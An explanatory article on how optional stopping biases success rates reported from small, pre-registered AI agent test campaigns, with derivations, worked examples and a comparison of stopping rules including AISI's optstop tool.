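# Optional stopping and honest success rates in small pre-registered agent campaigns

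## What a small agent campaign measures

Optional stopping means deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far. In AI agent testing, it usually happens in good faith. A team runs an agent on a task a handful of times, stops once it has the successes it was aiming for, and reports successes divided by runs. That rate is too high on average, even if the team announced its plan beforehand and counted every run honestly. Fairly elementary probability is enough to calculate the size of the error, but the calculation only makes sense once it is clear what such a test measures.

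### Agents, and why their runs differ

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model inside a harness, the program that supplies the model's input text, gives it tools and controls when it continues. The agent edits a file or runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that agents change their surroundings as they work, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

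Two runs of one agent on one task can therefore end differently after a very small difference at the start. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally by drawing at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In practice, runs differ even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most likely token. This happens because computers round when they add decimal numbers, the rounding depends on the order of the additions, and that order can shift with the load on the server.

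Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made up of 500 software repair tasks and a method for scoring them. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Each configuration ran through the whole benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread.

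Those are averages over 500 tasks, and averaging hides much of the variation on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five repeats. Yet 16 of the 32 test points behind that score passed on some repeats and failed on others. A team that tests its agent on a single task has no other tasks to average over, so its results show this variation in full.

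### Why campaigns stay short

Most such teams make between 3 and 20 runs, partly because of cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out attacks on simulated computer networks. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", and the model completed it in three. For some older models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 runs up to 100 million.

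Other tasks cost much less. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and they made 584 runs. In one comparison of two agents, the projected cost was 8 cents to $1.86 a run. They could make so many runs partly because a computer scored the results. When a person has to read and judge what the agent did, the team runs out of scoring hours long before it runs out of computing budget. Time also limits the number of runs, since an agent may work for hours on one attempt and the team may need its answer this week.

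### The terms, and an example

Suppose a team wants to know how often its agent succeeds at a task. It publishes a plan to run the agent until it has succeeded five times. The fifth success comes on the seventh run, and the team reports a success rate of 5 of 7, or 71%. This report uses the same example throughout.

A *run* is one complete attempt by the agent at the task, scored as a success or failure. A *campaign* is a set of runs made under one protocol to estimate the *true success probability*, p, which is the chance that a run succeeds under that protocol. The team cannot observe p, only the *raw rate*, which is successes divided by runs with no correction (here 5/7).

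Because p is defined under the protocol, it depends on the model, harness, instructions, computing resources and scoring. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness. On another benchmark, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A team that changes such a setting halfway through a campaign is then measuring a different p.

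Two more terms describe how a method behaves over imagined repetitions of the same campaign. *Bias* is the average estimate over those repetitions minus p. If p is 60% and the estimates average 65%, the bias is five percentage points upward, though a single estimate may still fall below 60%. *Coverage* is the fraction of those repetitions in which the method's interval, such as "between 40% and 90%", contains p. A 95% interval method should have coverage of at least 95%. Neither property can be determined from one result, so a reader also needs to know what the team would have done if the runs had come out differently.

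That information is in the *stopping rule*, the condition that ends a campaign. "Stop after ten runs" and "stop at the fifth success" are both stopping rules, but only the second is optional stopping. A *pre-registration* is a dated public record of the protocol and analysis, made before the data are collected. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports four recent pre-registered studies of crime in a simulated town of AI agents, with 79 runs in all. All three authors had helped design the technology under test. To limit the effect of that interest, they registered each study before its first main run and reported every run.

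Pre-registering a stopping rule prevents a team from choosing the rule after seeing the results, but it doesn't remove any bias the rule itself causes. If a campaign ends when it reaches a target number of successes, its raw success rate will overestimate the true rate on average.

### The binomial model

If the team fixes the number of runs n in advance, the standard model for the number of successes S is the binomial distribution:

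P(S = s) = C(n, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

Here C(n, s) counts the orders in which s successes can fall among n runs. For seven runs and p = 0.7, the chance of exactly five successes is 21 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3² ≈ 0.32. With a fixed n, the raw rate S/n is unbiased, since it averages exactly p over repeated campaigns, but it varies widely. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), about 0.17 in this case, so an error of 17 percentage points in either direction is ordinary. An agent that fails half the time would still get five or more successes in a fixed set of seven runs about 23% of the time.

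The model rests on two assumptions. One is that p stays the same throughout the runs. A team that rents its model over the internet cannot guarantee this. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka stress that, although they pinned the version of every agent and the name of every model, the provider could still change the build, load or routing behind a name at any time. The same name can also refer to an upgraded model. When AISI tested a later checkpoint (a version saved further along in development) of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier checkpoint. Pooling these results into "9 of 20" would not estimate either checkpoint's success probability.

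Sometimes the same configuration gives different results for no obvious reason. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports two campaigns with the same settings, one over 87 tasks and the other over 50 drawn from them. Results varied between repeats on 25.3% of tasks in the first campaign and 46.0% in the second. Either drift at the provider or an unlucky or unrepresentative draw of 50 tasks could explain the gap. A simple check for drift is to compare the early runs with the late ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this for their 156 runs on one model, and the two halves had the same average score to four decimals. With seven runs the check has little power, so the assumption that the configuration behaved the same way throughout rests mostly on how carefully the team froze its set-up.

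The other assumption is that the runs are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the chances of the next. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run its own container, an isolated working environment, so nothing carried over. Independence fails if the agent keeps notes between runs, if it finds files left by an earlier run, or if an engineer adjusts the instructions after a failure. It also fails if one problem affects several runs, such as a slow server that makes them all time out. Runs that tend to succeed or fail together give less information than the same number of independent runs, and if all seven always had the same result, they would give only as much information as one.

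### Once in k tries, or every time

"The agent can do the task" has at least two meanings. It may mean that the agent succeeds at least once if someone lets it try k times, or that it succeeds on all k. Under the binomial model the first has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the second pᵏ. Papers on agents usually write them as pass@k and pass^k. For five tries they differ enormously:

| True success probability p | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
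|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

Which measure matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones cares about the middle column, while an airline whose agent decides refunds without supervision cares about the last. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the airline case with an agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, so it will treat identical customers differently.

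The Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used the 26 of its airline tasks that had passed an earlier check for errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allows it. The researchers caution that this setting may make the agents look better than they are, since many work best at a higher temperature.

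They score consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five identical outcomes score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* currently lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87 for the 15 agents. These scores fairly closely limit the possible gap between the two meanings of "can do", which over five runs is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once but not every time. Each of those tasks scores either 0.64 or 0.96 less than 1. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the gap is therefore between about 14 and 20 percentage points for the most consistent agent and between 47 and 70 for the least consistent.

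The newest models in that study date from spring 2026, and later models have not closed the gap on all tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran 13 agents, including GPT-6 Astra, three times on each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. GPT-6 Astra showed no gap on one group of tasks. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not get any task right all three times.

The table's formulas apply to one task with one p, so they give wrong answers when p is a benchmark average. Bjarnason and colleagues report one agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same p of 34.4%, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others. A good benchmark average is therefore weak evidence about the particular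 task a team cares about, which is a decent reason to run a campaign on that task, even a short one.

A campaign on one task estimates the success probability p, and the other two quantities can be calculated from p if the model holds. Any error in p carries over to both, and is proportionally larger in the chance that every attempt succeeds. For example, the agent's chance of five successes in a row is 18% if p is 71%, but 12% if p is 65%.

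### What 5 of 7 leaves open

In the example, the team registered its rule, followed it and left nothing out. Its seven runs still differ from seven runs fixed in advance, because the team fixed the number of successes and left the number of runs to chance, the reverse of the binomial set-up above. Only a success could end the campaign, so the last run had to be a success and the two failures had to fall among the first six. The raw rate is 71% under either design. The open questions are whether 71% is the best estimate of p or the rule calls for a lower number, and how far below 71% p could be before five successes in seven runs would be surprising.

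## Why stopping at a target inflates the success rate

Under the stopping rule in the example, the estimate should be below 71%. When a campaign stops at a target count, here its fifth success, its raw success rate is on average higher than the true rate p, by about 4 percentage points if p is 60% or 70%. This bias comes entirely from how the campaign ends. Other rules that end a campaign after good results have the same bias, and for some it is much larger.

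### Short campaigns report high rates

In the simplest case, a team stops at its first success. Suppose its agent has a 50% chance of success on each run. Out of every 16 such campaigns, on average 8 end after one run, with a success rate of 100%, 4 end after two runs (50%), 2 after three (33%), 1 after four (25%), and 1 takes longer. The average reported success rate is 69.3%, well above the agent's true rate of 50%.

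Together, the 16 campaigns contain 16 successes in about 32 runs, which is the correct 50%. The average of the reported rates is too high because it gives every campaign equal weight, and the campaigns with the highest rates have the fewest runs. A team that succeeds on its first run stops and reports 100%, although further runs would, on average, have lowered that rate. Teams that fail at first keep going, which raises their rates from 0%.

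A target of five successes reduces this effect but does not remove it. If p is 50%, the campaign takes ten runs on average. Finishing three runs early gives a rate of 5/7, or 71%, which is 21 points too high. Finishing three runs late gives 5/13, or 38%, which is only 12 points too low, so the two errors do not cancel out.

A campaign that stops at a target number of successes always ends on a success. Leaving that final run out of the counts of successes and runs gives an unbiased estimate of the success rate, (r − 1)/(N − 1) for r successes in N runs.

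Stopping at a target is still a legitimate sampling method. Statisticians call it inverse binomial sampling, and it goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wanted to count blood cells without wasted effort. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling*, Haldane (1945) pointed out that counting a fixed 1,000 cells gives more precision than needed for a common type (20% ± 1.3%) and too little for a rare one (1% ± 0.31%). Someone who doesn't know p beforehand can't tell how large a sample to take. Counting until a set number of the wanted cells turns up solves that problem, because the sample grows when the cells are rare. A team testing a new agent has much the same problem, because it doesn't know the agent's success rate beforehand.

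### How large the bias is

Let r be the target and N the run at which the campaign stops, so that the raw rate is r/N. For the campaign to stop at run n, that run must succeed and the other r − 1 successes must fall somewhere among the first n − 1 runs. Mendo and Hernando (2010), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, give the resulting distribution and its average:

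P(N = n) = C(n − 1, r − 1) · pʳ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, with E[N] = r/p

The average raw rate is r times the average of 1/N, which is awkward to add up directly. Bruss and Paindaveine (2025), in *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks*, studied a different stopping rule, but one step of their proof works here too. It replaces 1/n with an integral:

1/n = ∫₀¹ tⁿ⁻¹ dt, and therefore E[1/N] = ∫₀¹ E[tᴺ]/t dt

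The wait for a single success has E[tᴺ] = pt/(1 − (1 − p)t). A campaign with target r consists of r such waits, one after another and independent, so its E[tᴺ] is that fraction to the power r. Now let u stand for the fraction itself. Then t = u/(p + (1 − p)u), and u runs from 0 to 1 as t does. Changing variables gives

E[r/N] = r · p · ∫₀¹ uʳ⁻¹/(p + (1 − p)u) du

The expected reported success rate is a weighted average of p/(p + (1 − p)u) for u between 0 and 1, with weights r·uʳ⁻¹. The fraction falls from 1 at u = 0 to p at u = 1, so the average exceeds p. As r grows, the weights concentrate near u = 1 and the bias shrinks. For r = 1, the formula reduces to p·ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which gives the 69.3% above.

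| True success probability p | Stop at 1st success | Stop at 3rd | Stop at 5th | Stop at 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.6% | 37.6% | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 76.6% | 67.2% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| 70% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 82.8% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 92.3% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

The entries are average raw rates. For a quick estimate there is a simpler formula, and the way to it also explains the bias under other stopping rules. However a campaign stops, its average number of successes equals p times its average number of runs, provided the latter is finite. This result, Wald's identity, holds because no stopping rule can change the odds of a run that has yet to happen. Since successes are the raw rate times N, the identity says that E[rate × N] = p · E[N]. The covariance of the rate and N (a measure of how far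 they rise and fall together) is by definition E[rate × N] − E[rate] · E[N], so

bias = E[rate] − p = −Cov(rate, N)/E[N]

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves this for a broader class of experiments, in which the analyst also chooses among several sources of data. If shorter campaigns tend to have higher success rates, the covariance between the success rate and the number of runs is negative, and the bias is positive. If the number of runs is unrelated to the rate, there is no bias.

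Under the target-count rule, one extra run lowers r/N by about p²/r when N is near its average. The variance of N is r(1 − p)/p². Multiplying the two gives a covariance of about −(1 − p), and dividing by the average of r/p runs gives

bias ≈ p(1 − p)/r

With a target of five, this approximation is within half a percentage point of the exact answer everywhere in the table. It is poor for a target of one. At p = 50%, for example, it gives a bias of 25 points, but the true bias is 19. It also implies that halving the bias requires doubling the target, and so doubling the average number of runs.

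For a single campaign, the bias matters less than chance. If p is 70%, the raw rate at the fifth success has a standard deviation of about 16 points, four times the bias. Averaging several results reduces the random error but not the bias. If twenty teams with equally good agents each stop at the fifth success, the average of their rates has a standard deviation of under 4 points and still has an upward bias of almost 4 points. Adding up their successes and runs before dividing would remove nearly all of the bias, because the combined data are equivalent to one campaign that stops at its hundredth success, where the bias is about 0.2 points.

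### Adding runs when the first batch disappoints

Many teams have no target count and make a few more runs if the first few go badly. Suppose a team runs its agent five times. If at least four runs succeed, it stops and reports them. Otherwise, it makes five more runs and reports all ten. This extension rule looks conscientious because the team gathers more data and hides none of it.

If p is 60%, the chance of exactly four successes in the first five is 25.9% and the chance of five is 7.8%, so about a third of campaigns stop there. The two groups then report very different rates:

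| Campaigns | Share of all campaigns | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 5 runs | 33.7% | 84.6% |
| Continue to 10 runs | 66.3% | 53.7% |
| All | 100% | 64.1% |

Stopping at the target inflates the success rate by 4.1 points on average because the team adds runs only after a disappointing first batch. Over all campaigns, the first five runs average the true rate of 60%. The good batches raise that average by 8.3 points, and the others lower it by the same amount. The team then adds five runs to each disappointing batch. These new runs average 60%, so they halve the downward effect to 4.1 points, while the good batches keep their full effect.

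The rule inflates the chance of an impressive result even more than it inflates the average. Under it, an agent with p = 60% has a 36% chance of a reported success rate of 80% or more, compared with 17% when ten runs are fixed in advance. Nearly all the difference comes from campaigns that stopped at 4 of 5 or 5 of 5 and would have fallen below 80% if they had continued.

The bias doesn't depend much on p. It is 3.1 points at p = 50%, 4.3 at 70% and 3.3 at 80%. Drug researchers know the problem from early trials that measure success or failure in two stages and can stop after the first. *Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials* warns that such designs, especially those that minimise the average number of patients, can substantially bias the estimated success probability. This matters to anyone who adopts an extension rule to save money, because the saving and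 the bias both come from stopping early.

### Stopping at a target rate

A target-rate rule ends the campaign as soon as the raw rate reaches a set level, such as 70%. Any campaign that stops on target then reports at least 70%, whatever p is, so the reported rate mostly reflects the stopping rule. The number of runs needed to reach the target and how often campaigns fail to reach it are more informative about the agent.

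Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. A team runs it up to ten times, checks the success rate after each run from the fifth onward, and stops once the rate is at least 70%. Counting every possible sequence of results shows that 29% of such campaigns reach the target, whereas 17% would have seven or more successes if every campaign completed ten runs. The reported rate averages 79% among campaigns that reach the target and 43% among those that don't. The second average is below the true 50% because the stopping rule has already removed the lucky campaigns from that group. Across all campaigns, the average is 53.6%, which is 3.6 percentage points above the true rate.

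*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits (2020)* proves that this pattern holds generally for rules that stop when an average crosses an upper boundary. With a cap, campaigns that cross the boundary overestimate the success rate on average, campaigns that hit the cap underestimate it, and the net bias is upward. Anyone who sees only the successful campaigns, perhaps because the others went unpublished, gets the 79% figure.

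Without a minimum number of runs or a cap, the bias can be large. *Estimating π with a Coin* (Propp, 2026) considers a person who tosses a fair coin until heads first outnumber tails, then records the proportion of heads. This is like running an agent whose p is 50% until its success rate is above half. The recorded proportions average π/4, or 78.5%. Half of the sequences end on the first toss at 100%, and the rest end above 50% because heads lead by exactly one. Matt Parker, a mathematics writer, applied the rule to 10,000 coin flips recorded years earlier and got an estimate of π that corresponds to an average of about 81%.

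Waiting for a lead of two heads brings the average down to ln 2, or 69.3%, and Bruss and Paindaveine show that a lead of three gives 64.4%. They prove that, for p of 50% or more, the bias falls toward zero as the required lead grows. But larger leads take more tosses. Even for a lead of one, the average wait with a fair coin is infinite because a few sequences fall far behind and take an enormous time to recover, so no real team could follow such a rule without capping the number of tosses.

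Suppose an agent has p = 50% and its runs are independent. A team that watches every run and decides when to stop using only past results can raise the average raw rate to at most 79.3%. This limit comes from the Chow–Robbins game, in which a player tosses a fair coin, stops at will and receives the proportion of heads. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) gives 79.3% as the average result of perfect play. Some of the best moves are surprising, since the player should continue with two heads and one tail but stop with five heads and three tails. A team can come close to this limit without such a complicated strategy, because simply stopping at the first lead gives an average of 78.5%.

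A stopping rule can bias the success rate upward even if it isn't defined by a count or a rate. Shin and colleagues call a rule "optimistic" if changing one failure to a success, with all other results unchanged, could never make the campaign end later. Every such rule either raises the average rate or leaves it unchanged. Examples include "stop after three successes in a row" and an engineer's informal habit of stopping once the agent seems to have learned the task.

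### Stopping on bad news

Stopping on failures biases the success rate downward. A team might halt at its first failure to investigate it, then report the success rate so far. If p is 80%, one campaign in five fails on its first run and reports 0%. Applying the earlier formula for r = 1 to failures instead of successes gives an average failure rate of 0.2 × ln(1/0.2)/0.8, or 40%. The reported success rate therefore averages about 60%, which is 20 points too low. Waiting for more failures reduces the bias, again to roughly p(1 − p) divided by the number of failures required.

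When a team wants the agent to fail, stopping at a target biases the result against the agent. If testers try to break its safeguards and stop at the first attack that works, their success rate for attacks is too high, and the agent looks less safe than it is.

Two-stage rules can also produce a downward bias. *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* (Bowden and Trippa, 2015) describes a cancer-trial design that treats 13 patients first and continues to a total of 34 only if at least four of them respond. Good first batches are averaged with later results, while bad ones become the final estimate. If the true response rate is 30%, the average estimate is 26.9%. The five-run extension rule extends the bad first batches instead, so its bias is upward.

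Bowden and Trippa found the same asymmetry in trials that send more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. A treatment that gets lucky early receives many more patients, so its estimate can drift back towards the truth, while an unlucky one receives few and its estimate stays low. A team that tries several prompts and gives most of its runs to the early leaders will therefore tend to underestimate each prompt's success rate. Picking the winner afterwards pushes its estimate up, as Shin and colleagues point out, because the winner is likely to have been lucky.

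### Stops that do no harm

The raw success rate is unbiased if the results did not influence when the campaign stopped. This is true of a fixed number of runs, a budget that pays for a set number of runs, or a deadline that would have fallen at the same run whatever the results. The number of runs can also be random, as when a power cut ends the campaign, provided the results don't affect it. Shin and colleagues give the example of flipping a separate coin after each observation to decide whether to stop.

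Looking at the results as they come in is also harmless, as long as nobody acts on them. The success rate is unbiased if the campaign would have ended at the same run even if some of its successes had been failures. For example, a team that plans ten runs and makes all ten has an unbiased rate, even if it watches every run. If the team instead sees five successes in the first six runs and stops because it decides it has seen enough, the rate is biased, even if the team never thought of itself as having a stopping rule.

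A fixed budget can bias the raw success rate, because a run's cost may depend on its outcome. A failed run often uses all the time or tokens it is allowed. Suppose a failed run costs twice as much as a successful one, the budget covers four successful runs, and the team finishes and counts whichever run is in progress when the money runs out. With p at 50%, the raw rate averages 44%. Two failures at the start use up the budget and end the campaign at 0 of 2, whereas a success in either of the first two runs leaves money for a third and sometimes a fourth. Fixing the number of runs instead of the total spending removes this problem, as does a budget large enough to pay for every planned run even if all of them fail.

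A budget can also inflate the success rate if it can grow after poor results. If a manager agrees to pay for five more runs because the first five were disappointing, the team has an extension rule, even if the extra runs are recorded as a budget increase.

### Why registration and honest counting leave the bias in place

The bias arises because a team that stops after a lucky start never makes the runs that would have corrected it. Every figure above assumes that the team followed its rule exactly and counted every run, so concealment can't explain the bias. Being more careful with the existing runs can't make up for the missing ones.

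*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer (2026)* shows the limits of fixing rules in advance. It tested when to restart a coding agent that seems to be stuck, using 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The work went in stages of 4 to 70 attempts, with each stage prompted by the results of the one before. The researchers froze each stage's task rule, intervention, outcome and stopping rule before they saw its outcomes. They say that this prevented changes within a stage but doesn't make the series equivalent to one pre-registered confirmatory study.

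Freezing the stopping rule in advance rules out the possibility that the team with 5 of 7 would have stopped at 3 of 3 with better luck, or gone on to twenty runs with worse. A reader who knows the rule can also calculate the bias, which is impossible if the team stopped when it felt right. But freezing the rule doesn't remove the bias. For an agent with a true success rate of 70%, the raw rate at the fifth success averages 73.8%, whether the team announced the rule a month earlier or made it up on the day and happened to stick to it.

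Optional stopping is better known for another problem, false positives in significance tests. Such a test measures how surprising the results would be if some baseline were true, for example that the agent succeeds only half the time. A false positive occurs when the test rejects a baseline that is true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* says that testing repeatedly "until a desired result appears" inflates the false-positive rate under conventional analyses. Suppose a team tests after every run whether its agent beats 50%, using the usual 5% threshold, and stops at the first significant result. If the agent's true success rate is exactly 50%, the team has a 9.9% chance of a false positive within 20 runs. With a single test after run 20, the chance would be 2.1%.

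False positives and biased estimates often arise together, but they are distinct problems. A false positive is a wrong verdict about one baseline, and statisticians can control how often it occurs by making each test stricter. Bias affects the estimated success rate itself, at every value of p between 0 and 1, even if no one tests against a baseline. A team can make its repeated tests strict enough to hold false positives at 5% and still report inflated rates, because campaigns that cross the threshold early tend to have been lucky.

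The target-count rule has the reverse effect, leaving the test valid but making the estimate biased. Reaching the fifth success by run seven is the same event as having at least five successes in the first seven runs. For an agent with p = 50%, the probability is therefore 23% whether the team fixed the number of successes or the number of runs. The ordinary binomial calculation can still be used to test 5 of 7 against a 50% agent, and it shows only weak evidence. However, 5/7 is not an unbiased estimate of p under this rule.

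## Choosing a stopping rule and registering it

A team can eliminate the bias by fixing the number of runs in advance. Any other rule should offer an advantage in return, usually a lower cost or a guaranteed number of successes to study. The table compares four rules that all stop by run ten. Each cell gives the average number of runs, then the bias of the raw rate in percentage points.

| Rule | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
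|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs, whatever happens | 10 runs, 0 | 10 runs, 0 | 10 runs, 0 |
| Stop at the fifth success, with a cap of ten | 8.8 runs, +3.0 | 7.1 runs, +3.6 | 5.6 runs, +1.5 |
| Five runs, then five more unless at least four succeeded | 9.1 runs, +3.1 | 7.4 runs, +4.3 | 5.4 runs, +1.3 |
| Five runs, then five more unless all five agreed | 9.7 runs, 0 | 9.1 runs, +2.4 | 7.0 runs, +3.0 |

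### What each rule offers

With a fixed number of runs, the raw rate needs no correction and the standard interval formulas apply. The team can also start all the runs at once, which it can't do if each run depends on the result of the one before. But the team has to pick the number without knowing p. If p is 10%, ten runs produce no successes 35% of the time, and the team learns little except that the agent's success rate is low.

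Stopping at the fifth success with a cap of ten saves about three runs on average when p is 70%, but only by collecting less information. The raw success rate then has a standard deviation of 17 points. Fixing the sample at seven runs in advance gives the same standard deviation with about the same number of runs and no bias. The better argument for a target count is Haldane's, that the sample grows automatically when successes are rare. A target count also suits a team that needs, say, five successful transcripts to examine.

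A cap limits that growth, but most teams need one, because an agent with p = 10% needs 50 runs on average to succeed five times. With a cap of ten runs, an agent that succeeds half the time misses the target in 38% of campaigns. The team has to report those campaigns too, because the campaigns that reach the target have an average raw rate of 65%, and reporting only them would overstate the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points on average.

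Planned batches, as in the third row, suit a team that runs agents in parallel or reviews results once a week. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says such a design remains statistically sound as long as the team writes the rule beforehand and the rule uses only results that are already in. Medical trials with planned looks at the data work this way. Batches also leave few ways for the campaign to end, so anyone can list them all and calculate the bias exactly.

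The last row is a crude version of stopping once the estimate reaches a set precision. The team stops after five identical results because they leave less uncertainty about p than five mixed results do. This pushes estimates away from 50%, upward for a good agent and downward for a poor one.

Teams that want to stop whenever they like can't rely on an ordinary confidence interval. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its coverage guarantee holds only at a number of queries set beforehand. A confidence sequence keeps its coverage wherever the team stops, but its intervals are wider, and the raw success rate is still biased.

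Sequential tests, which stop once the evidence clearly favours one of two hypotheses, are more useful in larger campaigns. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has dropped to 80%, with error risks of 5% and 10%. A fixed-sample test needs about 109 runs, while the sequential test averages about 52 if the agent is at 90%. (The paper gives 34 for an agent at 80%, but the standard approximation gives about 54.) With the usual boundaries, even a perfect agent needs 20 straight successes to pass, so a ten-run campaign cannot produce a pass.

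### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a team wants to claim that its agent succeeds at least 90% of the time. The cheapest evidence is an unbroken series of successes. An agent with success probability p succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ, and the 95% one-sided lower bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, gives the same formula in terms of failures, for tests of nuclear weapons at Sandia National Laboratories.

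| Straight successes | 95% lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 7 | 65% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The last number also appears in nuclear engineering. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) discusses a common safety criterion that needs as few as 59 simulation runs. The arithmetic is the same, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

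A good agent can easily miss such a standard. If p is 95%, the chance of 29 straight successes is only 23%, and even at 99% it is 75%. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the same difficulty with robot skills, which had to complete 100 episodes without a safety abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time passes that test 37% of the time, but passing shows only that the abort rate is below about 3.6%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. One-sided limits, like those in the table above, are somewhat lower for the same data. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) calculates that 99 independent cases without a failure give a one-sided 95% limit of 3% on the failure rate.

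A team that allows one failure needs 46 runs to support the 90% claim, and it has to choose that plan at the start. Suppose it instead aims for 29 straight successes and, after a single failure, decides to go on to 46 runs. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% then passes 7.2% of the time, more than the 5% risk the team thinks it is taking. Under the 29-run plan, the team can safely stop at the first failure, because the agent can no longer pass. Stopping there also shortens the campaign to about 9.5 runs on average for a 90% agent. It biases the raw success rate downward, so the team should report only whether the agent passed.

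Estimating p takes more runs when it is near 50%. A 95% interval of ±20 percentage points then requires about 24 runs, and one of ±10 points requires about 96.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

In August 2026, AISI published optstop, a tool for precision stopping that Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop*. As results come in, the program calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability, given the data and starting assumptions. It stops when the interval is narrower than a width the user chooses. In the main test, that width was 5 percentage points for a 97% interval.

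Under this rule, the program can stop repeating a single benchmark question, and it can stop the whole benchmark for one model once the overall average is precise enough. As a fallback for results too noisy to reach the target width, it fits a line through the recent widths and stops if they have levelled off. If neither condition holds, the evaluation runs to its full budget.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score (pass/fail, graded and continuous) with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, or 2,000 planned trials (1,980 in one case). Pilditch ran every trial and had the program record where it would have stopped, so the early and full scores came from the same data. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The early scores differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average,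 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. Pooled over the nine settings, the differences showed no sign of a systematic shift in either direction.

The optstop program has a safeguard for rare successes. A long string of failures gives a narrow interval near zero, and a plain precision rule would stop there, perhaps just before a success that showed the model could do something dangerous. So when the estimated rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. The main test did not trigger this safeguard, because the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

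Little of the saving applies to ten runs on one task. Even the pass/fail setting that needed the fewest trials used about 320 before stopping. By optstop's formula for a single question, ten successes in ten attempts give an interval about 25 points wide, and five in ten give one about 60 points wide, both far from the 5-point target. Reaching that target on a single task with p near 50% would take roughly 1,900 runs. With the settings from the test, the precision rule would therefore never end a ten-run campaign early, and the campaign would in effect have a fixed number of runs. The safeguard can't help much either, since an agent that succeeds 1% of the time fails all ten runs in 90% of campaigns.

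AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a plain-language account of the tool, acknowledges that leaner designs may save fewer trials but argues that cutting even a few is worthwhile when each one is long and expensive. A small team could achieve such a saving by accepting a wider interval, but it would then stop early mainly on unanimous results, and the bias shown in the last row of the first table would return.

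The width of an interval also doesn't guarantee its coverage. In one of Pilditch's simulations, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. A small team can usefully copy the cautious way of introducing the tool, which is to finish the planned runs, note where the rule would have stopped, and compare the results at the two points.

### What registration does

Registration makes the stopping rule known, and a reader needs the rule to choose the right estimate from five successes in seven runs. If the team had fixed the number of runs at seven, the unbiased estimate would be 5/7, or 71%. Under the target-count rule, which ends the campaign at the fifth success, the unbiased estimate leaves out that final success and is 4/6, or 67%.

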